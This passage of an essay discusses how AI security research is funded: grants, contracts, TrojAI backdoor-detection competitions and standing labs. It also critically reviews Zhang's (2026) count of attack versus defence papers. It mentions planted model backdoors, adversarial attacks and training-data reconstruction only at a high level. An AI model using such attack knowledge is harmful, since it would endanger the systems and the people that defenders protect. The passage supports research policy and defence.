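Thematic grants can cover many questions at once, and funders can make them specific, as the 2024 call shows. The weakness of these grants is that each team chooses its own models, attacks and measures. If one team reports 60% robust accuracy on photographs and another reports an AUC of 0.9 on malware, nobody can tell which made more progress. The Institute recognised this problem in the wider literature, noting that papers report the drawbacks of security measures unevenly. It asked for frameworks to compare drawbacks such as lost accuracy, extra computing and unfairness.

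A funder with one specific question can also commission research to answer it. The Ministry of Defence specified a contract to study whether explainability methods, which show what a network's prediction depends on, can expose vulnerabilities in machine vision. This gives the ministry close control but leaves researchers little room to propose a better idea.

Competitions with withheld tests produce the most trustworthy comparisons, because a team can't adjust its method to the test. Such competitions work only when the organisers can state the task precisely and score the answers. TrojAI's testers knew which models had backdoors because they had planted the backdoors themselves. No one could set up such a test of which weaknesses future models will have. Winning methods may also rely on patterns in how the designers built the tests, and several TrojAI detectors did poorly on models from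 other rounds.

A standing laboratory can follow a problem for years, which suits doctoral students and anyone who must keep up with new models. It can also build the trust needed for access to unreleased models or secret systems. But even a standing laboratory can change its priorities quickly. The Turing Institute dropped or finished 78 projects within months of a minister's letter. AI security gained from that decision, but a different minister could reverse it.

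The Turing Institute's calls and LASR have left less public evidence than TrojAI, whose final report documents failures as well as successes. This may be because British agencies wanted answers for their own use, which is a legitimate aim. But outsiders can read the research questions and not most of the answers, which makes the design of the British programmes harder to judge.

### Does the field reward attacks over defences?

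Funders must also decide how to divide money between finding weaknesses and fixing them. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that the field favours attacks. Zhang took 16 reviews of AI security research and labelled the papers they cite by main contribution. After duplicates were removed, there were 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, or 1.24 attack papers for every defence paper.

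The balance depends on where researchers publish. Papers from security venues numbered 189 on attacks and 90 on defences, while those from AI venues were nearly even, at 332 and 297. Individual conferences differed more:

| Type of conference | Attack papers per defence paper |
|---|---:|
| Computer vision (CVPR, ICCV, ECCV) | 4.64 to 17.00 |
| Security (USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, NDSS, ACM CCS) | 1.95 to 3.50 |
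| General AI (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI) | 0.71 to 0.95 |

The figures for two of the vision conferences are exactly 10 and 17, so each may be based on a single defence paper. The gap between attacks and defences opened in about 2016 and was widest in 2021. It has narrowed since 2022, but Zhang warns that this may only reflect the time reviews take to cite new work.

Zhang's explanation is that attack and defence papers face different standards. An attack only has to break one system under one set of conditions, while a defence has to hold against every attack reviewers can think of, on many models, without making those models slow or inaccurate. Attack papers may also use favourable conditions. For example, attacks that reconstruct training data from a model's updates often work best when each update comes from a single record.

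The difference in standards is partly justified. A company that relies on a defence needs it to work against whatever attacker it faces, and adaptive attacks have broken many defences that passed easier tests. A stronger criticism is that reviewers are too lenient with attacks. For example, the stickers that hid traffic signs from academic models about half the time worked in fewer than 7% of tests on production cars.

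The count is weaker evidence than the argument about standards, because it depends heavily on the choice of reviews. Counting duplicates, the 16 reviews together cite 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers, a ratio of 1.40. One review of black-box evasion cites 172 attack papers and five defence papers, and leaving it out lowers the ratio to 1.10. Another, of certified robustness, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers, and leaving out only that review raises the ratio to 1.92. Zhang acknowledges that citations in reviews aren't a direct measure of what the field produces.

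Zhang examined 21 further surveys. For the 15 that allowed a comparison, the average ratio of attacks to defences was 2.15, but averaging ratios exaggerates the lead of attacks. For example, a survey with twice as many attacks as defences has a ratio of 2, and one with twice as many defences as attacks has a ratio of 0.5. Their average is 1.25, even though the two ratios cancel out.

The first of two replies Zhang considers is that researchers must understand how systems fail before they can protect them, so a young field should produce more attacks. This is reasonable for AI agents, whose weaknesses researchers are still discovering. It is less convincing for evasion of image classifiers, which researchers have studied for more than a decade. Zhang also points out that the gap widened as the field grew.

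The stronger reply is that too little is done to turn defences into working protection. A defence may need new hardware, slow a product down or require years of maintenance, and another paper would not solve these problems. Companies also make many of the most effective changes without publishing research on them, so a count of publications would miss most of this work. OpenAI and Google, for example, changed their interfaces to protect their models' last layers, and this became widely known largely because the attackers wrote a paper.

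Zhang accepts much of this, and widens his recommendation to include engineering, realistic evaluation and better ways for companies to share what they have learned. He still argues that private defences don't give the field a shared body of knowledge. He is right, but this is a better argument for funding tests and deployment than for funding new defence methods.

Zhang leaves open which incentives would help. TrojAI is one example to build on. Its teams earned credit for detecting backdoors in unseen models, so a simple method could beat a novel one by working better. But it lacked attackers who knew how the detectors worked and were trying to defeat them. A funder could add a second group of teams, give them full details of each defence, and pay them for breaking it. Defenders would then be paid for defences that survived, and failed defences would be published instead of going unreported.
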